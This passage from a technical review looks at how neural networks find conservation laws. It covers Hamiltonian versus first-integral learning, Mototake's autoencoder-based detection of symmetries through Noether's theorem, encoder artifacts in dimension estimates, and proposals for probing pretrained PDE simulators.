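Wiemann and Melchior point out that H is a first integral, not the Hamiltonian. A first integral determines which contour a trajectory stays on, but not how fast or in which direction the system moves along it. A Hamiltonian determines the whole motion through Hamilton's equations, but these require each position to be paired with its momentum, and the latent coordinates have no such pairing.

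For the mass on a spring, the energy (q² + p²)/2 and the amplitude r = √(q² + p²) are equally good first integrals. Using the energy as H in Hamilton's equations gives the correct motion, a rotation at the same rate for every amplitude. Using the amplitude instead gives dq/dt = p/r and dp/dt = −q/r, a rotation at the rate 1/r, so a swing half as wide would take half as long. Wiemann and Melchior push the gradient of H towards length 1, which for circular orbits favours the amplitude.

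Fitting the Hamiltonian H to known energies makes its values correct, but this is not enough. Hamilton's equations also need a position and a momentum, and a smooth distortion of the latent space changes which coordinates could serve as them.

### From a network's symmetries to a conservation law

Mototake (2020), in *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics*, goes in the other direction, from symmetries to conserved quantities. The method starts with an autoencoder trained on pairs of successive states, each giving positions q and momenta p. A trained autoencoder tends to pull points back onto the surface where its data lie, much like the pull network in AI Poincaré. This makes it a detector of symmetries:

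1. Apply a candidate transformation, such as a rotation, to all the data.
2. Feed the transformed data to the autoencoder without retraining it, and measure the average squared reconstruction error E.
3. Repeat for many random matrices, drawing each with a probability proportional to exp(−N·E/2σ²), where N is the number of data points and σ is small. Nearly all the samples are then transformations that leave the data on the surface.
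4. Fit a smooth curve or surface to the sampled matrices and find its direction at the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. This gives the smallest version of the symmetry, a shift (δq, δp).
5. Solve Noether's equations δq = ∂G/∂p and δp = −∂G/∂q for the conserved quantity G.

A small rotation in the plane shifts (x, y) by (−y, x) and (p_x, p_y) by (−p_y, p_x). The function that satisfies the equations in step 5 is G = x·p_y − y·p_x, the angular momentum. The data must include both the current state and the next one, because a symmetry must preserve the motion as well as the set of states the system visits.

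Mototake tested the method on constant-velocity motion, a particle under a central force, and the Reynolds model, a simulation of collective motion. It worked on the first two, whose laws are well known, and the result for the Reynolds model agreed with an earlier study.

The transformations act on named positions and momenta, so G is a formula in physical variables, but a physicist has to supply those variables. The search also covers only transformations that a matrix can express. It would miss a pendulum's energy, because the pendulum's motion in time depends on sin θ and a matrix can't express it.

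The physicist also chooses the width of the autoencoder's hidden layer. If that layer is wide enough for the network to copy any input, the reconstruction error is low for every transformation, so every transformation looks like a symmetry. If it is too narrow, the network reconstructs even the original data badly. Mototake treats the width as the physicist's choice of how far to simplify the system.

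### The system, the encoder or the designer

Suppose a function H of the latent vector stays constant over time. If every physical state has exactly one latent vector and no two states share one, H is also a function of the physical state. Evaluating H on encoded recordings then tests whether the physical system conserves it, whereas evaluating H on the model's own latent rollouts tests only the model.

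Some models do not meet that condition. *Learning PDE solution operators with variable initial conditions via Latent Dynamics Networks* (2026) trained a model with two latent variables on solutions that two parameters, amplitude and phase, describe completely. The model finds the latent vector for a new initial condition by optimisation. The same physical state could have two different latent vectors, and the latent space did not close into a loop as the phase completed a full cycle. In such a space, H could be constant along every trajectory and still take two values for the same state.

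An encoder can also capture constants unrelated to the dynamics, such as the brightness of the room or the position of the camera, which stay the same throughout a video but differ between videos. Encoding them would help a network pick the true future out of 1,024 candidates, so the objective of Martini and colleagues rewards it. These constants would add to the whole-dataset count and leave the trajectory count unchanged, so they would look exactly like conservation laws. The estimate of about 2 for the pendulum suggests that nothing like this varied much between those videos.

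The measured dimension also depends on how the encoder was trained. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) compared several encoders on data that varied only in the two coupling constants of a quantum field theory model. The Levina–Bickel estimate matched the true value of 2 for an encoder that learns by predicting embeddings, as LeWorldModel does. It was 3.68 for an ordinary autoencoder and 4.88 for a variational one, which adds noise to its latent vectors during training. These data involve no motion, but the same overestimate in a dynamics model could produce one to three false conservation laws.

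Setting the latent width or requiring circular orbits partly determines the result. Repeating the analysis with a wider latent space and new random seeds would help separate the effects of these choices from the physics. Latent coordinates differ between runs, so the comparison should use the values of H that two separately trained models assign to the same recordings. If both models rank the recordings in the same order or in exactly reverse order, the invariant is unlikely to be an artifact of one encoder. The damped control is still necessary, because two models with the same built-in assumption can agree and both be wrong.

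### Large pretrained simulators

Nobody seems to have run these unsupervised methods on the hidden states of a large pretrained simulator. The nearest work is Liao and Cao's study of Poseidon, which used labelled probes and swaps. On a much smaller scale, *Physics-Informed Neural Embeddings of PDE Solution Families* (2026) examined networks fitted to one-dimensional equations. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid, 2 to 4 principal components captured about 95% of the variance in a 20-dimensional latent space. The paper suggests that conservation laws may correspond to flows in such a space but leaves this for later work.

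Dimension counting would probably mislead on such models. The states of flows generated from p random parameters fill at most p + 1 dimensions, one for each parameter and one for time, however many variables the fluid has. A decaying flow never returns to an earlier state, so each trajectory is a one-dimensional curve. Subtracting the trajectory's dimension from that of the states would give p, the number of parameters used to generate the data, rather than the number of conservation laws.

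Lu and colleagues' method of comparing whole trajectories looks more promising, because for waves it used the distribution of local features instead of the full state. Pretrained models already compute local features, such as Poseidon's 768 activations at each location. A simple version would add up these activations over the grid and search, without labels, for weighted sums that barely change within a simulation but differ between simulations. The search would probably find total mass and momentum first, since both are linear in the input, so it would also have to be run on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the model for comparison.
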